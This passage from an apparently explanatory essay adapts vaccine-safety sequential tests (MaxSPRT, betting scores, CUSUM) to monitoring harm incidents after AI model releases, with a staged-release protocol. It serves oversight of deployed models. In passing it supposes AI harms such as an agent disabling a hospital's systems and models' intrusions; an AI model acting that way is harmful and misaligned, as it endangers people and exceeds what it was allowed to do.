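| 2 | 1.8% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 25.0 | 23.4 |

The method keeps false alarms near or below 5% as long as the errors don't exceed the allowance. Each allowed error delays the alarm by roughly two units, or a little under 2.5 when no errors occur. The paper doesn't name the unit, but the values are consistent with a count of observed events, since a test of this length typically detects a doubled risk (RR = 2) after about seven expected events, or 14 observed ones. If that is the unit, each allowed error would delay the alarm by about five weeks at RR = 2 for a developer expecting one leak a month.

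Silva and Maro compare this drawback to buying insurance that may prove unnecessary. They also tested the method on records from nine data sites, using a medical product with a known side effect. At the first look, 16 of the 20 events were in the treated group, the minimum for an alarm. An allowance of one raised that minimum to 17, which would have delayed a correct alarm until a later look.

### An allowance and a minimum count compared

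A minimum event count and an allowance for errors both prevent an alarm on the first event or two. The minimum count lowers the threshold for later events, but the allowance raises it throughout surveillance.

In the data-leak example, M = 4 permits an alarm if the fourth leak arrives within 24 days or the tenth within 120. One duplicate can therefore trigger an alarm with only three real leaks in the first window or nine in the second. Allowing for one error would raise the thresholds to five reported leaks in roughly the first 24 days or 11 in the first 120. If there was no more than one error, at least four or ten of those leaks, respectively, would be real.

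A developer worried mainly about chance clusters of early events should set a minimum event count. A developer that expects to discard some events later needs an allowance for them, which it can combine with a minimum count.

### Which AI corrections fit the method

The method suits corrections that remove a few events, one at a time, at a rate the developer can predict. This happens, for example, when a user withdraws a complaint, two support tickets turn out to be about the same conversation, or a report turns out to concern another company's chatbot. Silva and Maro suggest basing the allowance on how past data changed between updates. A developer could save a copy of the old model's complaint records each week and later check how many had disappeared.

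Duplicates in public AI data are probably too common for an allowance alone to handle. Silva and Maro consider an allowance of two sufficient when about 10% of the data are wrong. In the X data, 22% of the posts were duplicates. That rate would put four or five duplicates in a count of 20, more than the largest allowance in the simulation. The AI Incident Database has about 4.7 reports per incident, so nearly four-fifths of its reports are repeats. Duplicates therefore have to be merged first, with an allowance for those that merging misses.

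When duplicates are less common, the developer can save effort by waiting to merge reports until the raw count reaches the threshold set for incidents. Someone can then read the reports, merge those that describe the same incident, and raise the alarm only if enough separate incidents remain. Merging can only lower the count, so the number of incidents can't reach the threshold before the number of reports does.

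Other corrections are far too large for the method to handle. If investigators trace 20 counted incidents to one outside fault and count them as a single event, the total falls by 19 at once. A change in the definition of misconduct can reclassify a whole category of incidents, as happened when Anthropic reconsidered its models' intrusions. An allowance large enough for such changes would make the test nearly useless. The developer would do better to apply the new definition to the baseline as well and start a new test, though each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

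Silva and Maro note that investigators can add events discovered late to the next test without inflating the false alarm probability, because the missing events made the earlier counts too low. But late discovery can delay a signal, and the delay can be long for AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, among incidents with both dates known, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days. Adding late events is also safe only if the developer searched just as hard for incidents when it built the baseline.

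The expected count may need correcting too. Suppose the developer discovers that automated traffic, which never leads to complaints, made up a fifth of the new model's conversations and none of the old model's. An expected count of 20 should then have been 16, and every earlier test used a threshold that was too high. The allowance for Poisson data covers only events that weren't real, and treats the expected count as known.

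## Comparing two models at the same time

When a developer releases a new model in stages, some users have the new model for some weeks while the rest still have the previous one. The developer can compare harm events from the two groups as they arrive, instead of relying on an old baseline. The users of the previous model serve as a *concurrent comparator*, a group observed over the same period as the monitored one.

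### How the binomial test works

The binomial MaxSPRT tests how events divide between the two groups, regardless of how many occur. Suppose the two models handle equal numbers of conversations. If the new model adds no risk, the chance that the next event comes from it is 1/2. If the new model doubles the risk, it produces two events for every one from the old model, and that chance rises to 2/3.

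More generally, let s be the new model's share of use. The chance that the next event comes from the new model is s × RR / (s × RR + 1 − s), which equals s when RR = 1. If c of the n events so far are on the new model, the test statistic is

LLR = c ln((c/n)/s) + (n − c) ln(((n − c)/n)/(1 − s))

As in the Poisson version, the statistic is zero when there is no excess. Silva and Kulldorff explain that surveillance ends when the test raises an alarm or when the two groups together reach a preset limit of N events.

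Suppose the two models are used equally, and the new one receives nine reports while the old one receives three. The LLR is 9 ln 1.5 + 3 ln 0.5 = 1.57. In the Poisson test, nine reports against a known expectation of three gave 3.89. The evidence is weaker here because the old model's count is also subject to chance, and its true average could easily be five.

The VSD used both versions when it monitored the meningococcal vaccine Menactra. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, compared illness in the 42 days after vaccination with illness in the 42 days after a routine check-up without the vaccine. For facial paralysis, the critical value of the LLR was 2.89. The first three cases were all in the vaccinated group, which raised the LLR to 2.08 by week 14. A case in the comparison group then lowered it to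 0.52, and by week 44 each group had four cases and the LLR was zero.

During a staged release, the new model's share of use keeps changing, so the developer has to judge each event by the share at the time. Suppose the new model has 10% of use in the first week and 50% in the second, and a news story triples reporting for both models in the second week. A harmless new model might then have three of the first week's 30 reports and 45 of the second week's 90. Its average share of use is 30%, so a developer that pools the two weeks expects 36 of the 120 reports and sees 48. Pooling causes this excess, which disappears if the developer tests each week's reports against that week's share. Silva and Kulldorff's software allows for ratios that change over time.

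### Which kinds of publicity cancel out

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) illustrates the advantage of comparing two things at the same time with an example from Wald. Two guns fire at a target at the same moment in gusty wind. The wind changes the chance of a hit from shot to shot, but it affects both guns alike, so the better gun should still score more hits.

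The equivalent result holds for event counts. If both groups' event rates rise or fall by the same factor, the probability that the next event comes from a particular group does not change. So if a news story about AI in general triples reporting for both models, the test's false alarm probability stays the same. The test also detects a real difference sooner, because more of the incidents are reported.

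Their data from a streaming company support the idea. Estimates that assumed a constant success rate for each version of a sign-up page became inconsistent with one another as data accumulated, so the rates must have been changing. Estimates of the ratio between the two versions stayed consistent.

Publicity that names the new model does not cancel out of the comparison. If a news story triples reports about the new model alone, that model looks three times as harmful. The developer could reduce this problem by not telling users which version they have, although some would probably work it out. The negative controls described earlier are still useful.

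Comparing two models at the same time doesn't remove differences between their users. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* notes that early vaccine recipients tend to be at higher risk of the outcomes under study. People who choose a new model on its first day may likewise use it more intensively or give it riskier tasks. Lieu and colleagues found 12 seizures in the vaccinated group and 20 in the comparison group. Chance could explain that gap, but they suspected that the groups differed in underlying health. Strict matching by age, sex, health plan and week would have left about half of the vaccinated group without a match, so they loosened the matching rules.

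An AI developer can avoid this problem by assigning users to the two models at random. Software engineers call this *canary testing* when a random group gets a new release before everyone else. With random assignment, the groups differ only in which model they use and by chance. Random assignment does not correct for the effect on reporting of a news story that names the new model.

The comparison also depends on recording the right model for each event. Suppose the new model has 10% of use and is no more harmful than the old one, and that users or staff attribute one report in ten to the wrong version. Of 100 reports, ten should belong to the new model. One of those is assigned to the old model and nine of the old model's are assigned to the new one, so the new model ends up with 18 and appears almost twice as harmful as it is. The developer should therefore take the version from its logs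 and not from the user's description.

### The minimum count that the comparison already contains

If two models get equal use and the new one is no riskier than the old one, the probability that the first four events all involve the new model is (1/2)^4, or 6.25%. That is too high for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, even before correcting for repeated looks. For five events the probability is 3.1%, so a valid 5% test needs at least five events to raise an alarm. In the facial paralysis example, four cases against none would have given an LLR of 2.77, just short of the critical value, and five against none would have given 3.47.

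This protection weakens as the new model's share of use falls, because even a few events on a rarely used model are surprising.

| New model's share of use | Fewest events that could justify a 5% alarm | Chance that all of them fall on a harmless new model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% |
| 33% | 3 | 3.7% |
| 20% | 2 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 2 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% |

A staged release often begins by giving the new model to a small share of users, so the developer may still want an explicit minimum of three or four events at first. Once the new model has half of the users, this minimum no longer has any effect.

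Small shares also make the test sensitive to events assigned to the wrong group. In an example from Silva and Maro, the comparison period is twice as long as the risk period, and all four events fall in the risk period. The probability of this happening by chance is 1.2%, low enough to raise an alarm under their plan. If one event turns out to belong to the comparison period, the probability of at least three of the four falling in the risk period is 11%. This error can't occur in the ordinary Poisson test, because its baseline comes from an earlier period. An allowance for later corrections must therefore cover events that move between the groups as well as events that are removed.

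### A test that can stop at any time

The binomial MaxSPRT requires a limit on the number of events, and a developer may not know how long it will keep both models running. A betting score doesn't require this limit. If the two models are used equally, the developer starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 4/3 for each event on the new model and by 2/3 for each event on the old one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

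If the new model is harmless, the two multipliers are equally likely and their average is (4/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1, so each event leaves the score unchanged on average, whatever has happened so far. Suppose the developer freezes the score if it reaches 20 and otherwise continues to the nth event. The average final score across many harmless models is still 1. If a fraction q of them reached 20, they would contribute at least 20q to that average. The other scores can't be negative, so 20q can't exceed 1, and q can't exceed 5%. This is true for every n, so the false alarm probability is at most 5% however long monitoring lasts and whatever makes the developer stop.

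*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews tests of this kind, which are called *anytime-valid*. An *e-process* is a score whose average can't exceed 1 at any stopping time if there is no added risk. The bettor may change the multipliers as data arrive, as long as each bet is fixed before the next event. The MaxSPRT breaks that rule, which is why it needs a higher threshold and a planned end.

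For the game to be fair, the events must also be independent. If every incident produces four reports, each incident multiplies the score by 3.16 or 0.20, and the average multiplier is 1.68. The false alarm probability could then be as high as 47%, so the developer still has to merge duplicate reports first.

### The price of a concurrent comparison

The multipliers 4/3 and 2/3 are the likelihood ratios for a doubled risk. If the new model doubles the risk, two-thirds of events occur on it, and the logarithm of the score grows by an average of (2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) = 0.057 per event. At that rate, the logarithm reaches ln 20 (3.00) after roughly 53 events across both groups, about 35 of them on the new model.

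A historical test with a correct baseline and T = 20 needs an average of only about 13 events in the monitored group to detect a doubled risk. That average excludes runs in which the test misses the doubling, whereas the betting score eventually detects it if monitoring continues. With T = 200, the historical test misses almost no doublings and needs about 18 or 19 events. The concurrent comparison is still much slower because it has to estimate the baseline from the old model's events as they come in.

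Most of the extra events are needed because the test uses a comparator, and fewer because it can stop at any time. In Maro and colleagues' earlier figures, the continuous two-group test needed about 44 events on average, although it ends after 112 events and misses one doubling in ten.

Detection time also depends on how the developer divides its users between the two models. For a doubled risk and a share s, the multipliers become 2/(1 + s) and 1/(1 + s). The following figures assume that all users together would send three reports a week if neither model added risk, and ignore the small amount by which the score overshoots 20.

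| New model's share of use | Multiplier for an event on the new model | Multiplier for an event on the old model | Events to alarm, both groups | Of these, on the new model | Weeks to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.91 | 98 | 18 | 30 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 0.80 | 55 | 22 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 53 | 35 | 12 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 202 | 192 | 35 |

Of the four options, splitting users evenly between the two models gives the fastest alarm. Giving the new model to a quarter of users delays the alarm by three weeks but exposes fewer people, with 13 fewer events on the new model before the alarm. Quickly moving 90% of users to the new model is the worst choice, because most people then have the harmful model while the users still on the old one produce too few events for a good comparison.

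The score for a doubled risk is slow to detect a very dangerous model. It takes eleven events to pass 20, even if all of them fall on the new model. The developer can instead put half of its initial stake on a doubling and half on a tenfold increase, and add the two scores. The bet is still fair, and the combined score can raise an alarm after six events if all of them fall on the new model. Detecting a tenfold risk then takes about ten events instead of 13 or 14, but detecting a doubled risk takes up to 12 more.

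### Monitoring without an end date

A betting score reacts slowly if a model becomes harmful after a long harmless period. With equal use and no added risk, the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.059 per event on average. After 100 such events, the score is typically around 0.003. If an update then doubles the risk, the alarm takes about 157 further events, instead of the 53 it would take if the score were starting fresh.

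A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by resetting any score below 1 to 1 before multiplying it by the likelihood ratio of the new observation (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*). In the developer's case, that ratio is still 4/3 or 2/3. Because a long harmless period can't build up a deficit, a doubling takes no more than about 53 events to detect, whenever it begins.

However, a CUSUM with no end date will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model stays harmless. Its users therefore control the *average run length*, the average number of observations before a false alarm. With a threshold of 20, the general guarantee for this kind of chart is very weak: an average run length of at least 20 events. The developer's chart actually averages between 300 and 400 events, or a little over two years at three reports a week. The chance of a false alarm within the first year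 is roughly one in three.

A betting score suits the weeks after launch, when the developer wants to know whether the new model has been worse since launch. A CUSUM suits later monitoring, when the model's behaviour could change at any time, provided that some users remain on a comparison model.

### Tests on deployed machine learning systems

Software companies already use anytime-valid tests to compare releases. Lindon and Malek describe a canary test at a streaming company in which users of the new version successfully started fewer videos because of a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The test detected the problem in less than a second, and the company stopped the release. Harm reports about AI won't give results this quickly, because they are much rarer than successful video starts and aren't logged automatically by the software.

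*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) extends canary tests from averages to whole distributions, such as the full range of delays that users experience. It also limits how long a test can run, since engineers must eventually decide whether to release the software.

Other researchers apply sequential methods to the inputs and outputs of AI models. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should monitor a deployed language model like an industrial process, by choosing a score for some property such as safety and watching for a lasting change in it. After an alarm, operators might recalibrate the system, have people review it or suspend a feature.

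Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, tested such a method on an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update, and needed only 30 earlier notes for calibration. Their monitors learned from past notes what kind of change to bet on, and detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. Hospitals could use such monitors because vendors often don't announce updates.

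The change they detected was largely an improvement. Many rheumatologists said the new drafts had better structure and less unnecessary information. A monitor that looks for any change will therefore raise alarms about safer models too, and somebody has to decide whether each change is harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the model's average loss rises too far above its normal level. That requires a measure of loss, which is hard to define for open-ended conversations.

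*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses an e-process to check whether a model's stated probabilities remain accurate. On a standard simulated benchmark, this method detected changes about as often as the best existing methods, but much more slowly when the change affected only part of the data. It could be similarly slow to detect harm that affects only one group of users.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared e-process monitors with a simpler rule that stops a model's answer or conversation when a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The simpler rule detected a similar share of failures and raised its alarms earlier. The quality of the safety score mattered more than the choice of test. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs, but with a general-purpose one they caught fewer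 than 80%. These monitors check one conversation at a time, so the results don't show which test is best for a running count of incidents. They do suggest that a developer should put more effort into identifying incidents correctly than into refining the statistics.

### A protocol for a staged release

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before launch, choose a few categories of harm and write down what counts as an incident in each. Lieu and colleagues chose outcomes that were well defined, serious, already present in voluntary reports and plausible as effects of the vaccine. In earlier pilot work, vague outcomes such as dizziness had seemed likely to cause false alarms.

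2. Assign users at random to the new model or its predecessor, and keep each user in the same group. Record each model's share of use, measured in a unit that fits the harm, such as hours of activity for agents.

3. Merge reports of the same incident, take the model version from the logs, and have staff judge incidents without knowing which model was involved.

4. Divide the 5% false alarm budget among the categories. With four categories, the developer might give 2% to data leaks and 1% to each of the others. The thresholds for the betting scores are then 50 and 100 instead of 20.

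5. Update the scores whenever a confirmed incident arrives. While the new model has less than about a fifth of use, also require at least three incidents for an alarm.

6. Write down in advance what an alarm will lead to. A reasonable first response is to stop expanding the release while staff check for errors and publicity. If the excess appears real, the developer can return users to the old model.

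7. Start a new plan with new scores for each model version, and keep the records of the old one.

Dividing the error budget among categories raises the threshold for each one, but the time to alarm grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. With equal use and a doubled risk, an alarm takes about 53 events at a threshold of 20, 69 at a threshold of 50, and 81 at a threshold of 100. The total false alarm probability stays at or below 5% even if the categories are related, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

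The developer could instead combine the categories in one test. Silva and Kulldorff's software can weight each outcome, so one data leak might count as much as five milder incidents. Evidence accumulates faster this way if several harms rise together. But a fall in common, mild incidents could hide a rise in rare, serious ones, and people may disagree about the weights.

Starting a new plan for each version also raises the chance of a false alarm over a year. Ten releases with a 5% limit each could have up to a 40% chance of at least one. A developer that wants to keep the annual chance at 5% could set the limit for each release at 0.5%, which means a threshold of 200 and about 94 events to detect a doubling. If an alarm only pauses a release for a few days, 5% per version seems more sensible.

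### Incidents that need immediate review

No minimum count or error budget should apply to the gravest incidents, such as when a model appears to have helped someone kill or an agent has disabled a hospital's systems. Waiting for three more cases to satisfy a statistical rule would mean accepting three more disasters. The developer should list these types of incident before launch and send any credible report of one directly to people with the authority to act.

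The reviewers need to establish whether the incident happened, how much the model contributed, and whether other users could encounter the same failure. They can do this without estimating the relative risk. They can search the logs for similar conversations, test whether the failure recurs, and switch off a feature while they investigate. If the old model fails in the same way, returning users to it won't help.

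Kulldorff and Silva object to raising an alarm after a single event when some adverse events are expected even if the product is harmless. Their objection is much weaker for events that should almost never happen. If a developer expects a harmless model to produce 0.01 incidents of some kind over its whole period of use, the chance of seeing even one is only 1%.

Vaccine authorities have also acted without waiting for a sequential test. Lieu and colleagues describe how officials issued national alerts and revised the information sheet for parents when VAERS had received only four reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after Menactra. Warning the public while vaccination continued was a proportionate response to four uncertain reports.

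Reading individual reports can also reveal a problem as quickly as testing. When Lieu and colleagues ran the historical MaxSPRT on old RotaShield records, it raised an alarm in May 1999, about the same time as voluntary reports began to reveal the problem.

### Harms that a concurrent comparison can miss

Comparing the models at the same time cancels the effect of publicity, but it can also hide real harm. If criminals discover a trick that makes both models give dangerous instructions, incidents rise in both groups and the test detects no difference, because it shows only whether the new model is worse than the old one. A developer should therefore also run a historical test, as the VSD did, even though a changing baseline makes that test less reliable. A signal from the historical test alone would suggest publicity or a problem common to both models, while a signal from both tests would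 suggest a problem with the new model.

If each version is compared only with its predecessor, risk can also grow gradually. If five successive versions each increase risk by 20%, the last is about 2.5 times as harmful as the model before the first. Detecting any one of those increases would take more than 700 events. The developer could keep a small group of users on a much older model, but this is expensive and may deprive them of safety improvements. If people can opt out, the users who remain in the group may also become less and less like everyone else.

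A more common difficulty is that developers replace models quickly. If both models are used equally, a doubled risk takes about 12 weeks to detect at three reports a week, and the developer may have launched another model by then. If each incident produces four reports, reaching 53 separate incidents would take about 47 weeks. Ramdas and colleagues show that a gambler may move to a new experiment without making the game unfair, so the developer can carry a score over from one version to the next. An alarm would then mean that at least one version was worse than its predecessor, but it wouldn't identify which.

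Rare harms take even longer to detect. If the developer expects one data leak a month across all its users and splits those users evenly between the two models, detecting a doubled risk would take almost three years. Detecting a tenfold risk would take less than two months with the score that combines bets on both sizes of increase, but by then the new model would have leaked about nine people's data. For a harm this rare, careful review of each leak will usually reveal a serious problem sooner than the statistical test will.

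Mistakes in recording the model version make these waits longer. If the two models are used equally, attributing one incident in ten to the wrong model doesn't cause false alarms, but detecting a doubling then takes about 89 events instead of 53.
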